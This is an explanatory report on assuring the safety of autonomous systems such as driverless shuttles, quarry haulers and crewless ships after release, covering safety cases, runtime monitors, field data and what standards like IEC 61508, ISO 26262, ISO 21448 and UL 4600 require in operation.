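# Assuring the Safety of Autonomous Systems in Operation: Standards, Runtime Monitoring and Supervision

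## Why does approval before release not settle safety in operation?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, crewless ships and some medical devices. Safety assurance means building justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe, and setting out the grounds for that confidence so that other people, usually a regulator, can examine them. Engineers have traditionally done most of this work before release. They analyse what could go wrong, design protections, test the result and submit the evidence to the regulator, which approves the product for service. Assurance in operation continues this work after release. It covers the checks that a system runs while it is working, the people who supervise it, and the use of field data to find out whether the reasons for approving it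 still hold.

### Basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm, in the definition of Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body. A bus that can pull away with its doors open presents a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to Electropedia's *risk* (2013), so a scraped bumper every week may be a smaller risk than one struck pedestrian every ten years. Residual risk is the risk that remains once designers have added their protections. If an interlock cuts the motor whenever a door is open, the residual risk is mostly the chance that the interlock fails.

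The interlock is an example of functional safety, which the IEC (2022), in slides on its general standard IEC 61508, defines as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly. A rubber edge on the door also protects passengers, but it is not functional safety because nothing in it has to operate. Standards define a scale of integrity levels for safety functions. The level rises with the risk that a function controls and determines how rigorously engineers must develop that function. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). The brake controller on a bus would need a higher level than its reversing beeper.

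An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as city streets with a 30 km/h limit, in daylight and without snow. When the vehicle can no longer meet the requirements that follow from its ODD, a fallback has to take over, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) explains. The fallback is a simpler behaviour, typically meant to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state such as a stop at the kerb.

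A safety case is commonly defined as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*). A safety case for a new railway signalling system might argue that two trains can never both receive a green light for the same stretch of track, and include the failure analyses and test records that support the claim. The application and environment matter a good deal, as *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a humanoid robot that could work in a retirement home or in a factory. Even if the robot is physically the same in both places, the hazards differ, so the protections must differ too.

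### A shuttle and its assumptions

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* divides a safety case into requirements, evidence, the argument that connects them, and context. Context is the part that engineers most easily overlook, and it includes the design assumptions, which are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings that must be true for the case to hold. Drawing on the literature and on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, Kelly and McDermid report that many existing safety cases leave their assumptions implicit.

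Suppose a town wants to run a small driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital, at no more than 20 km/h. One hazard is a pedestrian stepping into the road, so the safety case must include a claim that the shuttle can stop in time. At 20 km/h it covers 5.6 metres each second. If the computer takes half a second to react, the shuttle travels 2.8 metres before braking begins. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 5.1 metres (the square of the speed, divided by twice the deceleration), which gives a stopping distance of about 8 metres. The sensors can detect a pedestrian at 15 metres, so the calculation leaves a margin of about 7 metres.

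The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only under four conditions. The road must offer enough grip for that braking rate. The sensors must detect every pedestrian at 15 metres in all weather within the ODD. Passengers must be seated, because a hard stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor. Technicians must inspect the brakes every month and replace worn parts, because a vehicle with worn brakes may not decelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

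These assumptions also interact. If wear halves the braking rate, the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop, which is still within the 15-metre detection distance. If dirt on a sensor cuts the detection distance to 10 metres, a shuttle with good brakes still stops with 2 metres to spare. With both faults, it hits the pedestrian at roughly 11 km/h, a collision that testing each fault separately would not reveal.

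In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat wrote out dependences of this kind for autonomous haulers in a simulated quarry as "safety contracts", each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. One contract guarantees that a hauler travels safely at 20 km/h, on the assumption that its obstacle detection, braking, steering, path and speed show no deviation and that there is no obstacle or curve within its 10-metre tracking range. The contract makes clear that the guarantee lapses if an assumption fails. The hauler may still be safe, but its engineers no longer have an argument that it is.

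### How a sound case fails after release

The main claim in Hawkins and colleagues' argument pattern is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Their guidance, however, covers only what engineers do before deployment and excludes the management of safety in operation. That boundary is reasonable for a guide, but it means that evidence gathered before deployment has to support a claim about years of later operation. Kelly and McDermid observe that the first version of a safety case often has to rely on predicted behaviour, so it will almost inevitably need updating, even if nobody alters the system.

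A safety case that was convincing at approval can fail because an assumption was wrong from the start, or because the environment, the system or the way people use it changes.

Even careful engineers can make an assumption that is wrong from the start and learn this only once the system is in service. The shuttle's engineers might measure the 15-metre detection range with adults standing upright on a test track, then find in operation that the sensors detect a person in a wheelchair at only 9 metres. Component failure rates are a more traditional example. The safety case contains an estimate, and Kelly and McDermid note that operational data may later contradict it.

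Assumptions that were true at approval can become false when the environment changes. A hedge grows over a bend on the shuttle's route, or the hospital opens a new entrance and pedestrians begin to cross in a new place. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) argues that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that analysts can identify beforehand and that stays the same for the life of the system. Many of these assumptions may be false for a complex autonomous system. Requirements can also change. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft, aviation authorities added a regulation on inadvertent deployment, and every affected safety case had to meet a new requirement even though no aircraft had changed.

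The system changes too, through both wear and deliberate modification. Engineers replace an obsolete part, correct a fault, or add a feature. Because the parts of a safety case depend on each other, one such change can have what Kelly and McDermid call a "ripple effect" through the case. They also cite the British Magnox nuclear reactors, whose operators wanted to run them for longer than the original safety cases had assumed. Software makes change far more frequent. A new version of the shuttle's perception software might detect wheelchairs at 20 metres but take a fifth of a second longer to do it, which would add more than a metre to every stopping distance.

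Finally, people adapt to a machine once they know it. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains, where the safety argument depends on drivers heeding the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The argument then no longer holds, even though the equipment works as designed. On the shuttle, regular passengers might learn that the ride is smooth and stand near the door to get off first. The town might also start running the service after dark because the evening trains are popular. Fisher and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the safety analysis is likely to break down completely when people use a system in a way its designer did not anticipate.

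With machine learning, initial assumptions are more likely to be wrong and changes in the environment are more likely to be damaging. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so the objectives are, as McDermid and colleagues put it, not directly defined. To teach the shuttle to recognise pedestrians, developers supply many labelled images rather than a definition, and they assume that these images resemble what the shuttle will meet. The usual test is poor at checking this large assumption, because developers often take the test images from the same collection as the training images. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) caution in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set can give too much confidence, because relying on it presumes that most future data will be like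 the data already seen. If the developers collected all their images in summer, a score of 99% is weak evidence that the shuttle will detect pedestrians under umbrellas.

For the same reason, changes in the environment are a bigger problem for a learned classifier than for a hand-written rule. A rule to brake for any object within 10 metres works equally well before and after electric scooters become popular. A classifier trained before then may label a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the planning software may then predict walking pace for someone moving as fast as the shuttle. Ellis and colleagues add that there are so many possible situations that deployed systems will probably encounter some they have never experienced, and must still act in them.

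### Three loops of operational assurance

It is convenient to divide operational assurance into three loops by timescale, each of which runs from an observation to a correction.

On-board checks work in milliseconds to seconds. Their main element is the runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a stated condition holds. Fisher and colleagues describe a sensor that should send an update 20 times a second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can infer a malfunction and disregard the sensor, rely on others or notify an operator. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to catch because it sends wrong data at the expected rate. Detecting an anomaly is ineffective if the response comes too late for safe intervention, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026). At full speed, the shuttle covers its 7 spare metres in about 1.3 seconds, which leaves no time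 to consult anybody.

Human supervision works on a timescale of seconds to hours. A person in a control room may provide remote assistance, which means giving advice or confirmation without steering, such as confirming that the shuttle may pass a parked van. The same person could take every shuttle out of service when fog comes in. Because supervision depends on a working connection, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for safety-critical protection on the machine itself that still works when remote services are unavailable.

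Organisational learning takes days to years. The operator and manufacturer gather reports from service, look for patterns, and revise the design, the ODD, the maintenance schedule or the safety case. Useful signals include more than failures. For example, if protective interventions become more frequent from month to month, safety margins may be shrinking even though every intervention succeeded. A safety case is called dynamic if engineers re-evaluate parts of it against such data, a term that *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits to Denney, Pai and Habli.

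Responding to wet leaves on one bend of the shuttle's route would involve all three loops. An on-board monitor detects wheel slip and slows the shuttle at once. By mid-morning, a supervisor has seen four slips at the same spot and closes that part of the route. Over the following weeks, the town arranges autumn sweeping, and the engineers revise their assumption about grip, which they had based on measurements from June. The monitor could not have corrected that assumption, because it only compares wheel slip with a preset limit.

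Methods for passing information from one loop to another are less mature than the loops themselves. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* reports broad acceptance that the safety cases of autonomous systems need monitoring, but found no explicit argument in the literature for how runtime monitors keep a case valid. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly states that methods for detecting deviations at runtime generally lack a strong connection to design-stage verification results.

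### Testing before release and learning in service

Approval before release still matters because evidence from service about a serious hazard tends to arrive as a near miss or an injury, and the people who share a street with the shuttle did not agree to take that risk. A company might also use the promise of later monitoring to excuse thin evidence before release. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that engineers should not update the assurance argument frequently, and that if they have to update it after operation has begun, it was invalid in the first place. That view is too strict for a vehicle whose surroundings keep changing, but it does stop a company from treating the released product as unfinished.

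The traditional approach also has successes. McDermid and colleagues point to London's Docklands Light Railway, a long-standing autonomous system, and say that such railways have good safety records. They explain that physical barriers control human access to the tracks and signalling controls the movement of trains. The environment is therefore to some extent part of the design, unlike town streets, which cannot be fenced off.

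Testing in advance cannot cover everything a system may encounter in an open environment. Fisher and colleagues note that in aviation the probability of a catastrophic failure typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and that a single aircraft would need more than 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers must therefore use analysis to argue for such a figure, and that analysis rests on assumptions. Assurance in operation can find false assumptions that no test would have revealed because nobody knew to test for them.

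The work can be divided by the kind of uncertainty involved. Ellis and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the variation between samples that more data cannot reduce (their example is a fair coin toss), from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a proposal for autonomous driving that addresses aleatoric uncertainty at design time and manages epistemic uncertainty during operation. This division seems right for the shuttle, as far as it goes. Engineers can measure how much braking distances vary on wet asphalt before the first passenger boards, but they can learn how the townspeople use the shuttle only once it is in service.

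But some questions are too dangerous to leave open until the system is in operation, so the choice of what to settle before release has to reflect how much harm a mistake could do. The town can wait until the service is running to learn how often delivery vans block the hospital stop, since a wrong guess delays passengers by only a few minutes, but it needs to know before release whether the brakes hold on the steepest part of the route.

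## What do safety standards require once a system is in use?

Standards set out agreed methods for engineering work, and a manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can more easily convince a regulator that its product is safe. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Six matter most for driverless vehicles. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deal with functional safety. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what the safety case of an autonomous product must contain. Two newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, cover artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles and automated driving systems as a whole. All six cover the period after release, but they differ in what someone must monitor and what must happen when a problem appears.

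### IEC 61508: failure records and proof tests

Before the 1980s, industrial safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers distrusted them, partly because software is easier to change than wiring and a change could introduce an unnoticed fault. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts these objections and the work that led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The standard covers the whole life of a safety system, from concept to disposal. In Part 1 of the current 2010 edition, clause 7.7 covers planning for operation, maintenance and repair, clause 7.15 covers the work itself, clause 7.16 covers modification and retrofit, and clause 7.17 covers decommissioning.

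Much of the work in operation concerns dangerous undetected failures, which disable a safety function without anyone noticing. For example, a valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working open valve until someone tries to close it. Technicians find such failures with a proof test, a periodic trial of the function. As Lundteigen describes it, staff record every failure and classify it as dangerous undetected, dangerous detected, safe or other. At regular intervals they recalculate the rate of dangerous undetected failures and use it to update the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function will not work when needed. They then compare the updated average with the limit for the required safety integrity level.

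For a single device, engineers commonly approximate the PFD as λτ/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between proof tests. The formula divides by two because a failure can occur at any moment between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose 100 of the driverless shuttles are in service, each with a standby brake that it needs less than once a year. The brake has to meet SIL 2, so its PFD must stay below 0.01. At release the engineers assumed one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), which gives a PFD of about 0.0044. Over three years the fleet accumulates 2.6 million hours. The engineers expected two or three failures, but the technicians find eight. That is about three per million hours, which raises the PFD to 0.013, over the limit. Testing every six months brings it down to about 0.0067.

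Shorter test intervals bring the brake back within its limit, but Lundteigen points out that they compensate for poor reliability without improving it, so engineers should also consider replacing the equipment. If the field data are better than predicted, the operator may test less often and save money.

Proof tests do not check the assumption about how often the system will need a safety function. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, a ProcessOnline article on the version of the standard for process plants, describes a plant whose operators had tested every safety device on schedule and had not changed the design. A change in how other equipment was operated and maintained had made demands on the safety system much more frequent, and a new calculation showed that the plant needed SIL 3, with a hundred times more risk reduction than it had. The author works for a vendor,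 and the article's numbers are slightly inconsistent (one demand a year appears as 0.1), but the mechanism is sound. If the shuttle's main brake starts to fail once a year instead of once a century, the standby brake has to be a hundred times more reliable to keep accidents equally rare. Proof tests would not reveal this change, but operators can discover it from records of when each safety function acted, which many plants already collect.

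Modifications follow a separate process. According to Lundteigen, its main purpose is to find any reason not to make a proposed change. It applies to software, hardware and written procedures, including new test intervals. Engineers often have to return to an earlier phase of the life cycle, and even a new alarm threshold may require them to revise the original hazard analysis. IEC says the software part of the coming third edition adds requirements on regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that it has not broken something that used to work.

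National committees received the draft of Part 1 of that third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for voting in February 2025. The last vote is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The clause numbers for operation stay the same. A note in the draft suggests a safety case as only one option for demonstrating conformity, so a company can follow IEC 61508 for decades without having a safety case to revise.

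The treatment of AI changes more. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions, because several properties the standard demands are difficult to achieve with a trained system. A trained system's specification, for instance, exists only implicitly in the training data. The IEC draft sorts algorithms into classes. Class I algorithms fall fully under the standard, while Class II algorithms do so only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to Class III algorithms, although the hardware that runs them can still have an integrity level. A computer could therefore meet SIL 2 while the neural network running on it had no rating.

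### Three reasons why a shuttle might brake late

One example shows how ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 differ. Suppose the shuttle has begun to brake late for pedestrians outside the hospital. Water may have corroded a camera connector. Or the camera may work, but the software doesn't recognise people under large umbrellas. Or the hardware and software may both perform as they did in testing, but a new bus stop opposite the hospital means that twenty people a day step out in front of the shuttle, when the safety case assumed only one.

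The corroded connector falls under ISO 26262, which addresses malfunctions. Part 7 covers production, operation, service and decommissioning, and its clause 7 deals with the time after the vehicle leaves the factory. The manufacturer has to monitor vehicles in the field, which Wiedenhofer's *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety* describes as evaluating the safety implications of customer returns and of failures on the road. In this case, a workshop would send back the connector, an engineer would find the corrosion, and the manufacturer would decide whether other vehicles need a better seal.

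The same process would probably miss the shuttle's failure to recognise umbrellas. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended functionality is safe and look for faults that make the vehicle deviate from it, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448. The shuttle has not deviated from its intended functionality, so if the town sent it to a workshop, the technicians would find no fault and return it to service.

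ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. It does no harm until a triggering condition, such as an umbrella in the shuttle's case, activates it. In an example from the standard, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The insufficiency is the system's weak classification, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads it to misread the sign.

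ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. Clause 10 of the standard covers the evaluation of known scenarios, and clause 11 covers unknown ones, for which engineers can only estimate the remaining risk before release. In traffic, the system then encounters scenarios that nobody thought of. The 2019 version had no clause on operation, but the current edition, published in 2022, added clause 13, which covers what the manufacturer should observe and a process for evaluating and resolving issues that arise. The scope includes foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger unbuckling a seat belt while the vehicle is moving, and remote assistance where it can create a hazard.

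Monitoring for SOTIF is harder than monitoring for faults, because a system can often detect a broken part but has no log entry for a pedestrian it failed to recognise. Someone has to infer the miss from other evidence, for example by reviewing the video after a late, hard stop.

At the bus stop, nothing has failed and the software recognises every pedestrian, but a number in the safety case has changed, and the claim that the risk there is low enough depends on it. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) addresses this situation. It requires a safety case for the whole product, which the manufacturer maintains for as long as the product is in use. Chapter 16 covers safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. An SPI here could be the number of people who step out in front of the shuttle per 100 kilometres. If the figure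 crosses its threshold, the manufacturer has to re-examine the claim, even if no one has come close to being hurt.

UL 4600 also covers both malfunctions and performance limits, since either can undermine a safety case. This breadth is its main advantage over the two ISO standards. One weakness is that an SPI can detect problems only with claims that somebody wrote down, and many safety cases leave their assumptions implicit. If the shuttle's engineers never stated how many people they expected to step into the road, they have no threshold for judging whether the new bus stop has raised that number too far.

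UL 4600 was consistent with other thinking when it first appeared in 2020. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, listed the minimum that an assurance case for an autonomous system should address, including whether the system is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will stay trustworthy as the environment changes, threats evolve and parts fail. They added that the public needs this confidence before deployment, so a company should be able to explain in advance how its vehicles will adapt.

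The standards overlap more than the shuttle example suggests. ISO maps the causes of hazardous events to the standards that cover them, and several causes appear under more than one. Foreseeable misuse and the effects of weather and other road users, for example, fall under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Bloomfield and colleagues also observed that standards on autonomous vehicles often duplicate each other and may not be aligned. A manufacturer's functional safety team and SOTIF team could each assume that an unusual report from the field is the other's job. Collecting all reports in one place before sorting them would avoid this.

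ISO 26262 is also being revised. The 2018 edition remains in force while ISO prepares the third. Part 7 was still a working draft in June 2026. The software part has reached the enquiry stage, in which national members comment and vote, and Part 8, on supporting processes such as change management, has an ISO ballot dated 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said the finished edition should not be expected before 2027.

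### AI components and complete driving systems

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that rely on AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. Clause 14 covers measures during operation. A trained model can perform worse when its surroundings change, so the manufacturer has to gather field data and check whether the assumptions about the model still hold. If the manufacturer retrains the model, it has to verify the new version, because a network that has become better at recognizing walking frames may have become worse at recognizing bicycles.

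ISO/TS 5083:2025 is a broader technical specification that covers complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must be ready to take over, whereas a level 4 system handles the fallback itself. The document replaced a 2020 technical report and combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity, so it addresses some of the overlap between the older standards. Its guidance extends from design to monitoring vehicles after deployment.

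| Standard and current edition | What must someone monitor? | Who must act? | How fast? | Must the safety case change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), Part 1, clauses 7.7 and 7.15–7.17 | Failures of safety functions, proof-test results, demands on the functions | The organisation that operates and maintains the system | Proof tests at the calculated interval; no fixed deadline for acting on failure data | No safety case required; a modification sends engineers back to the affected life-cycle phase |
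| ISO 26262 (2018), Part 7, clause 7 | Malfunctions in the field, returned parts | The manufacturer, with its suppliers | No fixed deadline | Yes, if a design change affects it |
| ISO 21448 (2022), clause 13 | Incidents without a fault, new triggering conditions, misuse | The manufacturer | No fixed deadline | The argument for SOTIF has to remain valid, so in effect yes |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), chapter 16 | SPIs tied to claims in the safety case | The manufacturer, subject to independent assessment | No fixed deadline | Yes, whenever field data contradict a claim |
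| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), clause 14 | Performance of AI components, changes in their input data | The developer of the AI component and the vehicle manufacturer | No fixed deadline | Yes, for the part that concerns the AI component |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025), guidance on the time after deployment | The whole driving system within its ODD | The manufacturer, with the operator of the service | No fixed deadline | Yes, as part of maintaining the case |

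The newer documents put more emphasis on revising the safety case, but the table shows little difference in how quickly the standards require action. IEC 61508 comes closest to setting a timetable because its calculation produces an interval for proof tests, but engineers derive that interval themselves. None of the six standards gives a manufacturer a set number of days to investigate a report or withdraw a vehicle.

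### Continuing airworthiness

Aviation law does set such limits. Continuing airworthiness covers all the processes that keep an aircraft safe to fly after its design is approved. They start with the approval, because the designer must supply maintenance instructions with the aircraft. Some of these instructions come directly from the safety analysis. If the analysis depends on finding a certain hidden failure within 1,000 flight hours, the inspection for it becomes a certification maintenance requirement, which an airline may not drop or postpone at will. A proof test under IEC 61508 follows the same reasoning, but in aviation the design assumption becomes a legal duty assigned to a named party.

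Aviation rules also set deadlines for reporting problems to regulators. In the United States, the company that holds the design approval must notify the Federal Aviation Administration within 24 hours of determining that a listed type of failure has occurred. European rules allow 72 hours after the company identifies a possible unsafe condition. If the authority agrees that the condition is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which may require an inspection, a repair or a limit on how pilots use the aircraft. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that does not comply with the directive.

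Aviation rules therefore specify who must act and how fast. They address the safety case less directly. Regulators approve an airliner based on a large body of documents that show compliance with specific regulations, and a directive usually changes the aircraft or its maintenance without requiring anyone to rewrite an overall safety argument.

A town shuttle could not simply adopt this system. It works in aviation partly because licensed mechanics maintain aircraft whose exact configuration is on record, and because designs change slowly, whereas a shuttle fleet might receive new software every month. The American reporting rule is also written for failures, malfunctions and defects, so it would cover an unrecognised umbrella about as poorly as ISO 26262 does. The named recipient and the deadline are the parts most worth borrowing, since neither depends on how the machine works.

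### Autonomous ships

Companies have built and tried out several autonomous vessels, but most relied on case-by-case approval for a limited range of operations, according to *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025). Each project argued its case to its own regulator, which makes the results hard to compare or reuse.

Barker and colleagues, who work for an engineering consultancy, propose adapting IEC 61508. Engineers would analyse hazards and assign integrity levels as they do now, then use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, to modify the later stages, from verification through to operation and maintenance. Higher integrity levels would require more rigorous evidence, as would a greater role for the AI. AI that can make decisions within the safety function is level A1, AI that is part of the safety-related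 system but cannot make such decisions is level A2, and AI outside the safety function that can still indirectly affect the ship's behaviour is level C.

This distinction matters in operation because a ship may switch modes during a voyage, perhaps crossing open water on its own and accepting direct control from shore near a harbour. Barker and colleagues therefore favour gradually expanding what the ship may do and collecting evidence at each step. They present the method as a source of evidence for a safety case, not a replacement for one. Their example of a collision avoidance system helps clarify the steps, but it cannot show that regulators would accept the evidence or that ships would be safer.

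The common framework that they want may eventually come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The IMO is developing a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, which it divides into four degrees, from crewed ships with some automated functions to vessels that operate without human intervention. In June 2025, Barker and colleagues described the code as still under development and expected a mandatory version by 2032. That same month, the IMO's safety committee agreed a timetable under which a voluntary code was due in May 2026, and a mandatory one would be adopted by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. So as of October 2026, no binding international code for autonomous ships is in force, and an owner who wants to operate such a ship still needs the agreement of individual national authorities.

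### Duties without methods

These standards require someone to monitor systems in the field and resolve any problems found, but they give little guidance on how much evidence is enough. ISO 21448, for example, illustrates an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable, with a rate of one accident per X kilometres. Its example of a validation target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. Each manufacturer has to supply its own X and Y, so two companies with identical field records could reach opposite conclusions about whether their vehicles were still safe, and each could claim to have followed the standard.

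The usual reply is that the omission is deliberate. A goal-based standard states an objective and leaves the developer to choose the means and justify the choice. The IEC draft works this way in part. It does not assign integrity levels to particular functions, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of the sector, and it expects committees in each sector to write more specific standards. Barker and colleagues dislike one-off approvals but call goal-based approaches fundamental for complex systems. The approach is sensible because a value of X that suits a shuttle at 20 km/h would be wrong for a lorry at 90 km/h, and a monitoring method that a committee fixed in 2018 might now be preventing the use of better ones.

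Industry has also shown that it can fill the gap. *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives process plants methods for updating failure rates and adjusting test intervals. The procedure Lundteigen teaches builds on it. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the British Department for Transport, sets out a framework for monitoring the safety of automated vehicles in use.

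The Norwegian example is encouraging, but it took time and favourable conditions. SINTEF published the first version in 2008, ten years after the first edition of IEC 61508. Plants use large numbers of similar valves and sensors, and a proof test shows clearly whether each one works. Two engineers with the same failure records should calculate much the same PFD and will compare it with the same limit. Nothing equivalent exists for unrecognised pedestrians, and companies may not even agree on what to count. The goal-based reply is therefore a persuasive defence of leaving methods open. It is weaker on how much evidence is enough, because an objective does little to constrain companies if each one decides for itself how to measure whether it has been met.

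It is weaker still on deadlines. Uncertainty about new technology is a reason to let the developer choose the sensor or statistical test, but it has little bearing on how quickly someone should read a report of a missed pedestrian. A goal-based standard can require each manufacturer to set its own time limits before release and justify them, even if a standards committee objects that it cannot compel anyone to report and that deadlines belong in law. The shuttle's manufacturer might commit to reviewing every late stop within two days, and to running the service at 10 km/h past the hospital until the review is done. An assessor could then judge whether two days was reasonable and, a year later, check the records to see whether the company had kept to it.

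## How do design assumptions become checks on a running system?

A safety case might assume that the road is dry, but a computer cannot check that assumption directly. An engineer has to choose a quantity that represents dryness, find a way to measure it, and decide which value should prompt a response. The standards leave this work to the manufacturer. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, object that engineers often monitor whatever data are available, or rely on judgement alone. They propose deriving the list of monitors from the safety case.

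### From a safety argument to a list of monitors

The method starts before release, with a complete safety case. Analysts ask of each claim, item of evidence, piece of context and assumption whether anything that could foreseeably happen in operation would defeat it. They write each answer as a challenge, a statement that would undermine that element if it became true. They also record the counter-evidence, the observation that would show the challenge had become true. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument, because it sets out the case for safety together with the possible case against it.

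For each item of counter-evidence, the analysts then specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger at which it counts against the safety case. Monitoring here includes workshop procedures for recording replaced parts as well as sensors on the vehicle.

The worked case concerns the component that detects objects for an autonomous car. The safety case claims that this component meets a particular safety requirement, and supports the claim with test results and with an account of how engineers designed and developed the component. The analysis produces nine items of counter-evidence, including these five:

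| Claim in the safety case | What could defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than the requirement allows | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | The rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10% |
| The test cases are sufficient for the operating context | The real context differs from the predicted one | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the test distribution |
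| The test platform represents the real vehicle | Someone has changed the vehicle | Changes to sensors, processors and similar parts | Notice of a modification |
| The design contains no hazardous errors | Errors come to light in use | Software bug reports | Notice of an error in object detection |
| Sound development ensures that the component can meet the requirement | The software has changed since release | The software version | An unapproved version is running |

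The other four items cover incident reports, time since the last camera calibration (the trigger is six months), camera drift, and loss of output from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

In testing, the component comfortably exceeded its requirement. A 10% rise in missed pedestrians would still leave it within the limit, so the trigger gives early warning. Investigators might find that another sensor compensates for the shortfall and document that as a rebuttal. If they find no rebuttal, they have to act, for example by lowering the cars' speed, and the safety case needs revision.

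Hawkins and Ryan Conmy argue that the method helps a manufacturer justify that its monitoring is sufficient, because every monitor is explicitly linked to a claim. An assessor can pick any claim and ask which monitor would reveal that it had become false. If there is none, the gap is easy to see, which is an advantage over a list compiled from habit. The links are weaker evidence that the set of monitors is complete, because they show that the analysts considered every element but not that they thought of every way to defeat it. Finding those ways still depends on engineering judgement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left case studies by independent engineers, and observation of the monitors in service, to future work.

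The first trigger is also hard to apply. If the car missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing, it would take about 200,000 miles to accumulate 400 misses. Chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about 20, so a 10% rise, or 40 extra misses, becomes reasonably clear only at around that distance. Someone also has to find the misses, because the car's log doesn't record them.

### Contracts, hazard analysis and formal models

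Engineers can also derive monitors without a finished safety argument. Ul Muram and colleagues, for example, derived safety contracts for quarry haulers from a hazard analysis. *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning Under Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) defines a contract as a set of variables V, a set of assumed behaviours A and a set of guaranteed behaviours G. A component M satisfies the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that it provides the guaranteed behaviour whenever the assumptions hold. A monitor should therefore check the assumptions in A.

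One quarry contract guarantees safe loading and unloading. It assumes, among other things, that radio commands take at most 50 milliseconds and that the hauler carries out onboard commands within 100 milliseconds. When delays in the simulation broke these assumptions, the guarantee no longer held. The team increased the time allowed for slowing and stopping, and updated the contract and the safety case to match.

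Contracts are especially useful for exposing mismatches between components. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) divides an emergency braking system into a safety supervisor, the vehicle's response and a prediction of the distance to the obstacle, each with its own contract. The vehicle's contract guarantees that its speed at the next step will be within half a unit of the commanded speed. Engineers can then check whether that is accurate enough for the other components.

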